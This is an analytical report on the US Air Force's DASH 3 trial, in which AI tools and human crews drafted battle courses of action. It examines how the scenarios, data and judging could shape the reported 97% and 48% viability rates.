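# How the Air Force's Fall 2025 DASH 3 Trial Scored AI and Human Battle Plans

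## What the trial tested and what the Air Force reported

DASH 3 was a two-week trial of military planning software that the US Air Force ran in Las Vegas in September 2025. The name stands for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, a series of short trials in which software developers and military crews each time work on one kind of battlefield decision. DASH 3 covered drawing up a course of action (COA), a proposed plan for which units do what, in what order and with what support, to achieve a stated effect. Crews from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom produced COAs for simulated battle problems, as did software from seven teams. In January 2026 the Air Force reported that 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", against 48% of the plans that people made. It also said the machines produced plans "up to 90% faster".

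The 97% and 48% figures are viability rates, meaning the share of plans that passed as acceptable. The 90% figure refers to speed. The Air Force also reported that people typically took around 19 minutes, while the software could produce plans in under one minute. A plan can be produced quickly and still be useless, so speed and viability need to be judged separately. A viability rate is also not a forecast of how often a plan would succeed in combat.

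| Figure | What it measures | Whose plans | The Air Force's qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Viability rate | The best tool's | "best in machine-class" |
| 48% | Viability rate | People's | none |
| Up to 90% | Speed against "traditional methods" | Software's | "up to" |
| About 19 minutes | Time to generate courses of action | People's | "typically" |
| Under one minute | Time to generate courses of action | Software's | an ability the systems "demonstrated", with no average |

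All five figures come from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force article published on 5 January 2026. Henley wrote it for the public affairs office of the 505th Command and Control Wing and quoted Col. John Ohlund, who led the trial, at length. The 97%, the 90% and the time of under one minute come from Ohlund's quotes, while Henley gives the 19 minutes and the 48% without attributing them to an official. The other main public source is Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), for which the outlet interviewed Ohlund within days of the Air Force article. It adds much detail and several caveats, mostly about how unfamiliar the problems were to the crews, but it is not an independent check on the Air Force's account because Ohlund was again the source.

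Later accounts tend to drop the qualifications in the right-hand column. By June 2026, *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) had reported on a trade site that AI systems made recommendations 90 percent faster than humans, with 97 percent viability. It omitted "up to" and attributed one tool's results to AI systems in general. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reported a viability rate for any of the other tools, so readers cannot tell whether the runner-up scored 95 percent or 50 percent.

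Ohlund also reported that the team saw no "hallucinations" during the trial. These are false or irrelevant outputs, a known fault of large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots). According to Henley, the developers had designed their tools to limit the risk of hallucinations, and the organisers watched the outputs for them.

### Who ran the trial

The Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS) Cross-Functional Team was in charge of the trial. ABMS is an effort to connect the Air Force and the Space Force so they can fight together across air, space and the other domains. It should eventually connect to a network for all the US services, which the Pentagon calls Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control. Brown explained in *Air Force plans to add ‘science’ to the ‘art’ of war* that the team sits under Air Force Futures, part of the service's headquarters, and tells buyers and industry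 what the network's software should do. The team does not build the network itself.

The 711th Human Performance Wing of the Air Force Research Laboratory, the Space Force and the 805th Combat Training Squadron helped to run DASH 3. The 805th, also known as the Shadow Operations Center-Nellis, hosted the trial at its unclassified site in downtown Las Vegas. Its commander, Lt. Col. Shawn Finney, told Henley that the classification level was deliberately kept low so that allies could take part. Collins, citing Ohlund's LinkedIn profile, wrote that Ohlund had commanded the 805th before becoming director of the ABMS team in June 2025. So the office that made the case for this kind of software also ran the test and announced the result. That is ordinary for a military development programme, but it is a reason to want to see the scoring rules, which the Air Force does not appear to have published.

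An official photograph in the 505th Command and Control Wing's *Human-Machine Teaming boosts battle management speed and accuracy* shows the trial in progress on 24 September 2025. The Air Force had posted its call for proposals on 11 July, with offers due on 8 August, less than seven weeks before the photograph was taken.

Henley counted seven teams, six from industry and one from the 805th's own innovation team, while Breaking Defense counted only the six companies. The Air Force did not name the companies, so outsiders cannot look up what sort of software scored 97%.

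Similar trials took place before and after DASH 3. DASH 2 dealt with choosing a weapon for a target. It was held at the same downtown site in July 2025, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. In May 2026 the same organisers chained three decisions together in one trial, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH* has since reported another two-week sprint.

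### The job and the plan

The software in these trials is for air battle managers, the service members who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. They work in command centres, ground stations and airborne platforms such as radar aircraft. *Air Battle Managers, DAF BATTLE NETWORK, a lethal combo* (Brown, 2025) describes how they receive information from a whole theatre of war and use it to allocate aircraft in real time and carry out what the commander wants. An Air Force caption compares one of them to an "offensive coordinator", the coach who runs the attack in American football. Maj. Greg Elliott, who works on battle-management software, told Brown that the most important skill is setting the right priorities, and that battle managers learn it through harder and harder simulations.

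Air battle managers have no authority to order a cyberattack or the use of a satellite, Ohlund told DefenseScoop in 2026, but they are expected to package such options for the general who does. Such a package is called a course of action. Henley said it is meant to map sequences of actions that fit the commander's intent. Henley's examples included long-range strikes, problems of jamming and radio signals, space and cyber problems, and moving aircraft to new bases.

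A course of action therefore includes more than a recommendation to use weapon X on target Y. It also includes a timetable, supporting units and a route for each of them. One bad part, such as a refuelling aircraft that arrives too late, may make the whole plan fail even if the rest is right. According to Ohlund, the software took into account risk, fuel, time constraints, the make-up of the force, and routing across the map.

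### One decision out of 52

The Air Force took this task from the Transformational Model, a framework that breaks command and control (deciding what forces should do and directing them to do it) into 52 decisions.

Col. Jonathan Zall developed the method in 2022. In the article on "science" and "art", Brown reported Zall's complaint that officers liked to call battle management an art, which ended conversations to which science could contribute. Other Air Force staff officials told FedScoop that companies were demonstrating sophisticated products based on flawed or outdated ideas of how battle management works. Such products might only help commanders make bad decisions sooner. The Department of the Air Force's *Request for Information (RFI) Transformational Model* (2023) described battle management functions in the military's existing diagrams as "often opaque activities with little if any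 internally defined structure". Without a structure, nobody could write a precise software requirement or compare two products on the same footing.

Each of the model's 52 "subfunctions" describes one choice and the information a person needs to make it. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* reported that they fall into four areas: battle command, battle planning, battle analysis and battle management. Thirteen belong to battle management, and DASH 3 tested one of those, which the Air Force calls Generate Battle COAs.

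Breaking Defense described generating courses of action as one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. That figure covers only battle management, while the figure of 52 covers the whole model. "Steps towards a plan" is a loose description, because some of the 13 come before there is anything to plan. According to DefenseScoop, "perceive actionable entity" is the decision about whether an object of interest should become a target, and "match effectors" is the choice of the available weapon system that suits it best. That match feeds into "generate battle courses of action", where the actions for the operation are assembled.

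Brown reported that the Air Force Research Laboratory and the ABMS team had already run a sprint on this decision in September 2024. The laboratory's notice for that event, *Request for Information (RFI) for DAF Generate Battle COAs Sprint Week* (2024), is the fullest public description of the theory. It describes the thirteen battle-management decisions as "distinct and orthogonal", meaning they do not overlap. The modellers deduced them from five general assumptions about war, among them that forces are never spread evenly, that information is incomplete and inaccurate, and that resources are limited. The decisions are supposed to hold for any era, organisation or doctrine.

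That claim is ambitious, and a planning trial cannot test it, but it makes a fairly clean experiment possible. If one decision can be separated from the rest, experimenters can give crews problems that call for that decision, change only the software, and measure how much performance changes from a baseline. The laboratory stated its hypothesis in nearly those words. The Air Force hopes eventually to have a small program, or "microservice", for each decision, and to use trial results to decide which ones to buy.

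### From a matched weapon to a full plan

The DASH 3 call for proposals describes the task in a few dense lines. Ohlund's example of a bomber that can reach its target by several routes helps explain them.

In the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025), the planner starts with a "matched effect-effector set". An effect is the change the commander wants, such as a destroyed radar. An effector is whatever brings about that change, which is the bomber here but could perhaps be a ship or a jamming unit elsewhere. The set also includes a "deliverable", presumably the bomb or missile in this case. By this definition, the planner does not choose the target or the weapon, because somebody has already matched them. If that match is poor, even a flawless course of action based on it would be a bad idea.

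Next the planner works out which other effects the main one depends on. Ohlund's bomber may need cyber support, refuelling, reconnaissance, and suppression of the enemy's air defences, and the mix changes with the route. A long route might need an extra tanker but little suppression, while a direct one might need more suppression but no extra tanker. Each route also has its own risks. The planner therefore has to consider the route and the support together, because the support available may determine which route makes sense.

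The planner uses these pieces to build what the laboratory calls a "web of events", the actions that the main unit and its supporters must take. These events depend on one another. For example, the tanker has to be on station before the bomber runs short of fuel, and the jamming has to begin before the bomber comes within range of the enemy's radar and last until it is out of range. In the 2024 notice, the laboratory added that the web may contain several alternative paths for the same unit.

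The plan must also take every participant, including the tanker and the jamming aircraft, to some "post-execution disposition", which means a stated position once the action is over. A strike that destroys the radar but leaves an escort without the fuel to get home is incomplete under this definition.

The last part of the task is ranking, which the 2025 call for proposals describes in a slightly muddled way. Its sentence about ranking is about putting in order the units or weapons that could achieve an effect, which belongs to the previous decision, Match Effectors. The notice for Match Effectors, which survives on the tender site BidNet Direct, has almost the same sentence, so the drafters probably carried it over. The 2024 version fits the task better. In it, the planner describes each path by its usefulness to the mission, its cost, and its upside and downside risk, which would give a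 commander grounds for preferring one plan to another. The Air Force clearly wanted some kind of ranking, but it is unclear from the public text whether a DASH 3 tool had to rank whole plans or only the units in them.

People do nearly all of this work today. The laboratory wrote in 2024 that several personnel usually share it, with software that "merely presents information". It wanted to learn from DASH 3 how fast and accurate a human-machine team (an operator working with a tool) would be, and how confident the operator would feel in the answer. The headline figures measure something slightly different, since they compare machine-generated recommendations with human performance.

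### Why a hypergraph

The laboratory expected the software to produce more courses of action than people could make sense of by hand, so it suggested that a hypergraph "may be the best presentation" of them.

In mathematics, an ordinary graph is a set of points and links, where each link joins exactly two points. In a hypergraph, a link can join any number of points. Formally, a hypergraph is a set of points *V* and a collection *E* of subsets of *V*. An ordinary graph is the special case in which every subset in *E* has two members.

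The difference matters for battle plans because a mission usually needs several kinds of support together. Suppose a strike works only if a bomber, a tanker, a jamming aircraft and a cyber unit all take part. An ordinary graph would need six links to join every pair, and a reader could not tell from those links whether this was one plan that needs all four units or several smaller plans that need two each. A hypergraph joins all four with a single link. The laboratory did not state this reasoning and cited only the volume of plans, but the structure suits the task.

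The volume grows quickly. In a hypothetical case where the bomber has three possible routes and there are two tankers, two jamming aircraft and two departure times to choose from, there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 courses of action if every combination works. Written out separately, they are 24 documents that mostly repeat each other. A hypergraph represents them as ten points (the bomber, three routes, two tankers, two jammers and two times) and 24 links, each joining five points. If one tanker breaks down, the operator can see which 12 plans are lost and which 12 remain without rereading anything.

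Ohlund made much the same case for having many plans. The colonel told Henley that machines offer "a rich solution space where many COAs are explored, but only some are executed", so that options stay open as the situation changes. On this view, the software produces options, and a person with the authority to order the strike still has to choose among them. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use at the time of the trial, and that none was meant to replace human planners on its own.

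## How the scenarios were built and what each side was given

Breaking Defense listed four problems from the trial: planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft after damage to their home base, gathering intelligence on an anomalous electromagnetic signal, and protecting a Navy ship that was disabled and adrift. It described the first two as standard Air Force tasks and the other two as more obscure. There may have been more, since neither the outlet nor the Air Force gave a total.

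Only one of the four scenarios is an attack. In the rerouting problem, the planner has aircraft with limited fuel and must find runways that can take them, and perhaps tankers to get them there. For the signal, the planner must choose a sensor, which is harder than it looks for someone trained on aircraft. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger, a battle manager at DASH 2, said he automatically thought of the RC-135, a reconnaissance aircraft, whenever something needed investigating. A satellite might do the same job without putting the aircraft at risk. The drifting ship is even less like an air battle manager's usual work, and some of the crews had probably never planned for one.

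Col. Jonathan Zall, the capability integration chief for ABMS, told DefenseScoop that battlefield problems "don't respect the boundaries of our services", so battle managers need solutions that go beyond Air Force aircraft. The DASH 2 simulations had included Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities. Nobody has published a similar list for DASH 3, but Ohlund described its problems as "multi-domain" and said they went beyond the normal training operators were comfortable with.

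The Air Force has not said who wrote the scenarios. The staff of the 805th, the host squadron, are the most likely to have written them. Henley (2025) reported in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that they wrote the scenario for DASH 1, the first sprint of 2025. Henley also reported, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, that the squadron's veteran operators designed the scenarios for a later sprint. The 805th entered a software team in DASH 3, so one of the seven teams may have included close colleagues of the people who wrote the scenarios. That would not explain the 97% rate, though, because Ohlund attributed the top score to a company.

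### One hour under pressure

Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the crews had multi-domain problems to solve in one hour, which could mean an hour for each problem or an hour for a batch. A batch is more plausible. DASH 2 had roughly 20 problems in a one-hour experiment. Crews also typically took about 19 minutes per plan, so an hour for each would have left them 40 minutes to spare. At that pace, a crew working on one problem at a time could finish only three in the hour.

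The pressure was deliberate. Ohlund did not want operators "sitting there waiting to solve a problem", and described a setting in which somebody is always demanding a plan immediately. Battle managers seem to work like this. Senior Airman Besner Carranza, who took part in DASH 2, told DefenseScoop that the job is difficult because so many taskings arrive at once. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the ABMS team, sat in front of a radar scope at the start of DASH 3 and called it "an eye-opening experience" to see how much information the operators had to handle, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

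So the hour simulated a battle in which problems arrive faster than a crew can deal with them. It was less realistic in that the crews in Las Vegas were unfamiliar with the systems and data they were using. Battle managers in a real fight would be just as rushed, but they would have trained on theirs for years.

### The briefing pack

Before the trial, both sides received the same briefing, which Ohlund put at "probably about 20 pages of documents". It included the commander's intent (a broad statement of what the commander wants to achieve) and spreadsheets of data on missiles, jammers and other systems, with each one's probability of defeating a given target.

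These were unclassified stand-ins for the real figures. Operators normally work on classified networks with real performance data, and it can take months to certify new software for those networks. Using invented or approximate data let six companies bring their tools in quickly. But experienced operators could not rely on the numbers they already knew, and some may even have been worse off if they remembered a real figure instead of the one in the spreadsheet.

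A small error in such numbers can make a plan fall short. In an invented example, a missile has a 50% chance of destroying a certain radar, and the commander wants at least an 80% chance of destroying it. If the shots succeed or fail independently, *n* missiles destroy the radar with probability 1 − (1 − 0.5)ⁿ. Two missiles give 75% and three give 87.5%, so the plan needs three. A planner who misremembers the 50% as 60% will calculate 1 − 0.4² = 84% for two missiles and send one too few, despite using the right method. The Air Force has not said whether DASH 3 plans had to meet such thresholds, but it gave both sides the data for these calculations.

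It is also unclear when each side first saw the material. The Air Force Research Laboratory promised to distribute "experiment details" with its July call for proposals. It had used almost the same sentence in its notice for the 2024 sprint on this task, explaining there that the details would come with "scenario planning materials". If the 2025 package was similar, the companies had some of the scenario about nine weeks before the trial. They may not have had the spreadsheets, though. One industry team at DASH 2 told DefenseScoop that the government would get better solutions if it released the data during the solicitation, which suggests it had not done so for that sprint. No public account gives the date the crews received their 20 pages.

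### Weather by hand

The simulation could not fully represent weather, so people added it by "white carding". In military exercises, a white card is a neutral controller's announcement of an event that the simulator cannot produce, and everyone then has to plan as if it had happened. Henley gave airfield closures and delays as examples from the DASH series.

Officials differed on how much the weather mattered. Ohlund told Henley that it "wasn't a primary focus", but SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, based on an interview with Finney, the 805th's commander, called weather data a key focus of DASH 3. Finney described weather as a "dilemma" for the crew to discuss and work around, and thought it might be difficult to code against.

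White carding may have made the weather easier for software to handle than it would be in a real operation. When an airfield closes, a program only has to remove it from its list and plan with what remains. Other weather effects require the planner to work out the consequences. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude said the DASH 2 tools made mistakes such as proposing a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. To avoid that mistake, a program has to connect cloud cover to how the weapon finds its target. Henley's examples suggest that the DASH 3 cards announced only closures and delays, in which case the tools never faced that kind of weather problem, but the examples may not cover every card.

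### The crews

Most of the operators had trained for air operations and had little other experience. Breaking Defense mentioned an enlisted airman with two years' training who had no experience with electronic warfare capabilities such as the jammers in the briefing pack. That airman would have had to learn what a jammer can do from a spreadsheet, then use one in a plan within the hour.

Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that the operators were a mix of junior and senior people, and that the organisers rotated them through the experiment, with the Canadian and British operators sitting "just as the U.S. operators were". (The magazine dated DASH 3 to December, which conflicts with the official photographs from September, but the details come directly from Ohlund and Finney.) The Air Force has not published the number of operators or broken down the results by experience. If the senior operators scored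 far above the 48% human rate, that rate would largely reflect which operators took part.

Inexperience with other services' equipment probably affected senior operators too. Mucheberger, a staff sergeant, said after DASH 2 that they lacked the training to make full use of such systems if a future conflict required it. Mucheberger thought this made the software more necessary, since it could suggest options an operator would not have thought of.

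### The software teams

Under the DASH format, developers have two weeks to build or adapt their tools. Discussing the errors at DASH 2, Claude told Breaking Defense that a two-week sprint leaves no time to build in "all the checks and balances", and that software for real use would need longer. DASH 3 probably began in the week of 15 September, because Claude described attending the start to reporters at a conference the following week.

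The only payment on record for this work was small. Federal Compass' *JADPACT GENERATING BATTLE COURSES OF ACTION (GBC) DASH EVENT* lists a $10,000 purchase order from the 711th Human Performance Wing to Rackner, an IT contractor in Maryland. The wing received 16 offers and awarded the order on 27 August 2025, with completion due on 26 September. The order does not link Rackner to any particular score. The other companies may have received similar sums. For the July 2026 sprint, G2Xchange reported a maximum of $36,000 per participant and a total budget of about $216,000, enough for six participants at that maximum.

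Ten thousand dollars might pay for one engineer for a few weeks. The companies presumably covered the rest themselves and brought code they had already written, so "built in two weeks" probably understates the work that went into a tool. Using existing code would suit Ohlund, who told SIGNAL Media that the team wanted to find out whether industry had commercial, off-the-shelf tools the Air Force could buy.

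Claude told The War Zone that many of the DASH 2 vendors were continuing in DASH 3. They had already spent two weeks on "match effectors", the decision just before this one. The organisers also held what Ohlund called "academic sessions" for industry on the Transformational Model, the requirements and the outputs they expected to see. The companies had to design everything between the inputs and those outputs.

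The six companies had also been through a selection. According to SIGNAL Media, the Air Force read many proposals and chose the firms that seemed to understand the problem best. If the 16 offers in the Federal Compass listing were for the whole event, which seems likely, ten firms missed out. The trial therefore compared firms chosen for their proposals with a human side that included people with two years' training.

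At the earlier sprints, developers also learned from the operators as they worked. DefenseScoop watched companies at DASH 2 test their code in 45-minute practice simulations, often with battle managers sitting beside them and telling them what was wrong. Some developers ran through the simulation themselves while airmen explained the problem. Capt. Steven Mohan, one of those battle managers, said the process "helped basically teach the vendors to speak the language". If DASH 3 worked the same way, the tools were built with some of the expertise of the crews they competed against.

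### What the best company did with the data

Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the company whose tool scored 97% "had normalized all the data" in the briefing pack, adjusted the spreadsheets and "translated all the narratives".

Normalising data means putting it into one consistent form. One spreadsheet might give a missile's range in nautical miles and another in kilometres, or two documents might use different names for the same aircraft. A person usually notices and adjusts, but a program may count one aircraft as two or assign a missile to a target it cannot reach. Translating a narrative presumably meant turning prose into something the program could apply. A sentence in the commander's intent about avoiding losses among tankers might become a rule that no tanker may fly within a certain distance of an enemy missile battery. Somebody has to choose that distance, which is itself a military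 planning decision.

Data preparation was known to be difficult. Mohan said the DASH 2 tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message, and took this as a sign that the Air Force could organise its data better. Companies at that sprint struggled to combine the sources into a common layer, and each devised its own workaround. The 97% score therefore reflects the work of the people who prepared the inputs as well as the program's performance. Ohlund did not say how long the preparation took or how much of it the company would have to repeat for a new briefing. If every change in the commander's intent required a day's work, the tool would be much less useful in a fast-moving battle than its score suggests.

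### Whether the comparison was fair

Colonel Ohlund acknowledged to Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately given the human operators stressful problems from outside their normal training. The outlet noted that the unclassified data was also a handicap for the operators, but argued that the AI tools had no joint military education or years of experience in an operations centre either, so the scenario and data were new to both sides.

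The reply is right about the data, but the contest was still uneven because new material is much harder for a person to absorb than for a program. An operator has to read 20 pages, learn them, and recall the right line an hour later under pressure to produce a plan. Breaking Defense reported that the humans often felt overwhelmed and forgot or misremembered what they had read, while the best tools retained all of it. "The computer does not forget," Ohlund said. The software's developers could also study the material, and at least one company did so thoroughly.

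A crew could therefore fail a problem because it planned badly, misremembered a figure, or had no member who had ever used a jammer. The published human rate does not distinguish between these causes. The tools' results are similarly ambiguous, since a company with mediocre planning software and excellent data preparation might have beaten one with better software and worse data preparation.

Some fairly cheap changes would help to separate these explanations:

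- Give the crews a searchable version of the briefing. If their rate rises sharply, memory was the main problem. Nobody has reported whether the DASH 3 crews could consult their documents during the hour, but the reports of forgetting suggest that they mostly worked from memory or had no time to look things up.
- Report the rate for each problem separately. Crews who did well on the airstrike and badly on the drifting ship would need training in naval operations more than they would need help with planning.
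- Give every tool the same cleaned data, or give every tool the raw documents. The differences that remain would then come mainly from the software.

The Air Force may have some of this information, but it has not published it. From what has been published, DASH 3 looks mostly like a test of how well each side could absorb new data and apply it quickly. That is part of a battle manager's job, and it may become a bigger part. In a war that involved every service, battle managers would have to use weapons they had never trained with, and a tool that stores every missile's range would help them a great deal. The result is much weaker evidence of how an experienced crew would perform on a familiar problem with its own data.

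### The baseline run

The Air Force described a more careful comparison for DASH 1. Henley reported that battle managers first worked through a combat scenario with only their existing tools and training, as a baseline. They then worked through "similar but not identical" scenarios with the software built during the sprint. The assessors compared the two to see how much the software improved speed and accuracy.

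This design has the advantage of comparing people with themselves. If one crew is unusually good, it is good in both runs. New scenarios in the second run also stop the crew from repeating its earlier answers. The weakness is that the unaided run always comes first, so any difference between the runs has several possible causes:

observed gain = effect of the tool + effect of practice + difference in difficulty

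Suppose a crew needs 16 minutes for a problem in the baseline run and 4 minutes with the software, a gain of 12 minutes. By the second run, the crew has also got used to the room, the stand-in data and the style of the problems, and might have needed only 12 minutes without the software. In that case, 8 minutes of the gain came from the software and 4 from practice. An easier second scenario would further inflate the software's apparent benefit, while a harder one, or a tired crew, would reduce it.

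Experimenters usually deal with this by having half the participants use the tool first. That is awkward in a sprint, because the tool does not exist on the first day and the developers build it partly by watching the unaided crews. It would be more practical to have a control group of crews do both runs without software, and their improvement would measure the practice effect. Henley did not mention a control group. Practice is unlikely to explain a drop from many minutes to a few seconds, but it could easily explain a modest rise in accuracy.

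Developers also learn between runs. The U.S. Department of War reported that developers at DASH 2 watched crews work without machine assistance before designing and testing their tools. If developers tune a program after watching one scenario, it will tend to do well on similar scenarios and less well on different ones.

Baseline runs appear in accounts of the sprints before and after DASH 3, but not in those of DASH 3 itself.

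| Sprint | Comparison described | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Planned: performance with tools against a baseline | Air Force Research Laboratory |
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Unaided run, then similar scenarios with tools | Henley |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Baseline run; people alone against people with tools | DefenseScoop; U.S. Department of War |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Machine-generated plans against human ones; no baseline run described | Henley; Breaking Defense |
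| A later sprint | Baseline runs, and baseline runs with companies' tools | Henley |

The closest thing to confirmation that DASH 3 included an unaided run is a general remark by Finney, who told SIGNAL Media that the squadron sets a baseline in its experiments because a new capability "has got to be measured against something". Finney did not describe the baseline for DASH 3. An unaided run is likely, because the same organisations ran all the 2025 sprints. If there was one and the 48% comes from it, that figure describes crews seeing the material for the first time, whereas the 97% may describe software that its developers had been adjusting for up to two weeks.

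## Who judged the plans and what counted as acceptable

The Air Force has not said who judged the DASH 3 plans, and it has not published the rules the judges used. Breaking Defense reported only that "the Air Force evaluated" the plans. Henley gave the share of human plans "considered viable and tactically valid" without saying who made that judgment.

Written scoring rules may well exist. They would probably be in the "experiment details" that the Air Force Research Laboratory promised with its call for proposals, but these do not appear to be public. The laboratory's *Broad Agency Announcement* (2025), the parent notice for the whole series, has eight attachments, mostly security forms and formats for technical reports, and none has a title that suggests scoring. The Department of Defense's *Decision Advantage Sprint for Human Machine Teaming (DASH) Event* (2026), which covers a 2026 sprint,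 included briefing slides and answers to companies' questions. These might explain how the organisers scored that sprint, though the rules could have changed since DASH 3.

The companies probably know more than the public. In its notice for the 2024 sprint on the same task, the Air Force Research Laboratory promised to share the results with participants and people inside government, but did not promise to share them with anyone else.

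### Who could have judged the plans

The best precedent is that 2024 sprint. According to JBSA News' *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation* (2024), members of the ABMS Cross-Functional Team "considered" the software's speed, correctness and completeness, and the user's experience of it. Battle managers and other operators had spent the last two days examining each team's solution. So the office that ran the programme seems to have done the assessing, with help from people who had used the tools. But "considered" could mean that the members marked every plan or that they read a summary.

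The laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing may also have judged the plans. Henley reported in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the wing collected data on operator performance, workload and teaming at DASH 2. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Fight's On!* (2025), the magazine of one of the wing's divisions, a team under Dr. Elizabeth Frost supported three DASH events. The wing therefore very likely handled data from DASH 3. But its specialists study how people work with machines, and they would probably have needed a battle manager to judge whether a plan made tactical sense.

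For DASH 1, Henley mentioned an "assessment team" but did not say who was on it. Some of the team could have come from the 805th, the host squadron, since its staff wrote the scenario and probably had an idea of what a good answer looked like.

The 805th had also measured this kind of work before the DASH series began. In AFCEA's *Figuring Out the Human Side of Command and Control*, Tina Hicks, a senior intelligence analyst at the 805th, described how a data team sat beside the experts and timed them on an older system. Other operators then ran the same scenario with new technology, and the analysts compared time and accuracy "based on the first group". The 711th helped with this.

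DASH 3 must have judged accuracy against something other than the crews' own answers, because the crews themselves scored 48%. The standard may have come from a panel of experts, an answer key or a program, and more than half of the crews' plans did not meet it.

A plausible guess is that the 711th gathered and analysed the data while experienced battle managers from the ABMS team or the 805th made the tactical judgments, but no public account confirms this for DASH 3.

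### The organisers' stake in the result

Every candidate had some stake in the trial's outcome. The ABMS team wrote the Transformational Model, and in 2023 the Department of the Air Force told industry that the model must supply "quantitative measures of performance" for comparing systems. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that the sprints were partly meant to test whether the model was valid. The team also helped choose the six companies, and some of its airmen worked on the seventh software team. A good result for software built around the model would strengthen the case for both.

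The Air Force Research Laboratory also had a stake. In *Fight's On!*, the head of the laboratory product line that includes Frost's project wrote that the project was central to a larger effort to come. The ABMS team and the 805th had asked the laboratory to lead future sprints.

None of this suggests that anyone deliberately skewed the scores, and both Ohlund and Maj. Gen. Claude have spoken openly about weaknesses in the sprints. But deciding whether a plan is "tactically valid" takes judgement, and someone who has argued for this software for years may unknowingly give a borderline machine plan the benefit of the doubt.

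The bias could also go in the other direction. Lt. Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, told Henley about being sceptical at first of using technology for such nuanced decisions, then trusting the tools more after working with them. If operators like Nguyen judged the plans, the same plan might have failed early in the trial and passed later.

### What the planning documents asked for

In the 2025 call for proposals, the Air Force Research Laboratory listed five questions for DASH 3:

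- How many decision opportunities does the human-machine team recognise or miss?
- How fast does it decide?
- How accurate or error-free are its decisions?
- How confident is the operator in its solution?
- Which technical attributes does the software need?

The laboratory also said it would assess the software on decision speed, correctness, completeness and user experience. The viability rate presumably comes from correctness and completeness, since speed and user experience don't make a plan workable.

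The published criteria for 2025 do not include risk or cost. In 2024 the Air Force Research Laboratory had asked whether anyone could measure the "utility, cost and risk" of a course of action. The organisers were still interested in this before DASH 3, since Ohlund told Henley that the next experiment would use machines to "help illuminate risk" and possible losses. Without published criteria for risk and cost, a judge might have counted a plan that destroyed the radar but lost two tankers as viable, or might have failed it as bad tactics.

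The laboratory did not define correctness in either notice, but Col. Christopher Cannon, who led the ABMS team in 2024, explained completeness to JBSA News. He said a complete answer accounts for all the assets "from start to finish" and covers all the available effectors and choices, so that the machine does not leave out options that are "physically possible and tactically sound".

Cannon's definition covers two things. The first is whether a single plan follows every asset from start to finish, which matches the task definition's requirement that every participant should end up in a stated position. The second is whether the whole set of plans covers all the good options, which a viability rate cannot measure. If a problem has 20 sound solutions and a tool offers only one, its viability rate is 100%, but it has missed 19 options that a commander might have preferred. A tool that finds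 all 20 and adds five bad ones has a rate of 80%, and it may well be more useful.

Cannon's phrase also resembles the label the Air Force later used for DASH 3. "Viable" could mean physically possible, and "tactically valid" could mean tactically sound.

Judging by DASH 1, "valid" may have included a check that the plan was allowed. Cannon spoke of DASH 1's "valid solutions" as "Battle Effects", which Henley described as recommendations that stay within constraints such as the rules of engagement. Henley also said the decision in that sprint was about which actions against an entity are "possible, permissible, and desirable", but this defined a different decision from DASH 3's, and Henley did not present it as a marking scheme.

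The table sets out this interpretation. Its examples of failure are invented, and the Air Force has not confirmed that it used any of these tests at DASH 3.

| Likely test | Wording in earlier sprints | A plan that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Viable: it can physically happen | "physically possible"; "possible" | The tanker arrives after the bomber has run out of fuel |
| Valid: the rules allow it | "permissible" | The route crosses airspace that the commander has closed |
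| Valid: a competent officer would do it | "tactically sound"; "desirable" | The bomber flies past a missile battery that a short detour would avoid |

Some tests leave more room for opinion than others. Two people with the same fuel data should agree about the tanker but could easily disagree about the detour, which takes time and may expose the bomber to another threat. The human rate is fairly reliable if most of the 52% of human plans that failed did so on fuel and timing, but it depends heavily on who was judging if most failed on tactics.

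It is also unclear whether a single mistake made a plan unacceptable. Breaking Defense took the result to mean that the best tool made fewer errors than the humans, but the number of errors is different from the number of acceptable plans. If one mistake were enough to fail a plan, a crew that made one small mistake in every plan would have a viability rate of zero despite making few errors per plan.

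### Where the pass mark falls

Participants in the sprints described many machine plans as nearly good enough. Nguyen told Henley that some outputs at DASH 3 were "about 80% solutions", imperfect but useful as a foundation. After DASH 2, Claude told The War Zone that some plans needed "just a little bit more" to become viable. The Air Force has not published a pass mark, so it is unclear whether such plans would pass.

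A hypothetical case shows how much the definition of "acceptable" matters. Two judges read the same 100 plans and agree about every fault. They find 48 plans ready to execute, 49 that need one small fix, such as having the tanker leave ten minutes earlier, and 3 that could never work. The lenient judge also accepts plans that a crew could repair quickly and so passes 97, while the strict judge passes only the 48 that are ready.

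| | Strict judge passes | Strict judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge passes | 48 | 49 | 97 |
| Lenient judge fails | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

In the example, the lenient judge reports a viability rate of 97% and the strict judge reports 48%. These are the two published figures, used here to show that a difference in pass mark alone could produce a gap that large. There is no evidence that the Air Force held the two sides to different standards, but it has not said that the same judges marked both or that they used one written rule.

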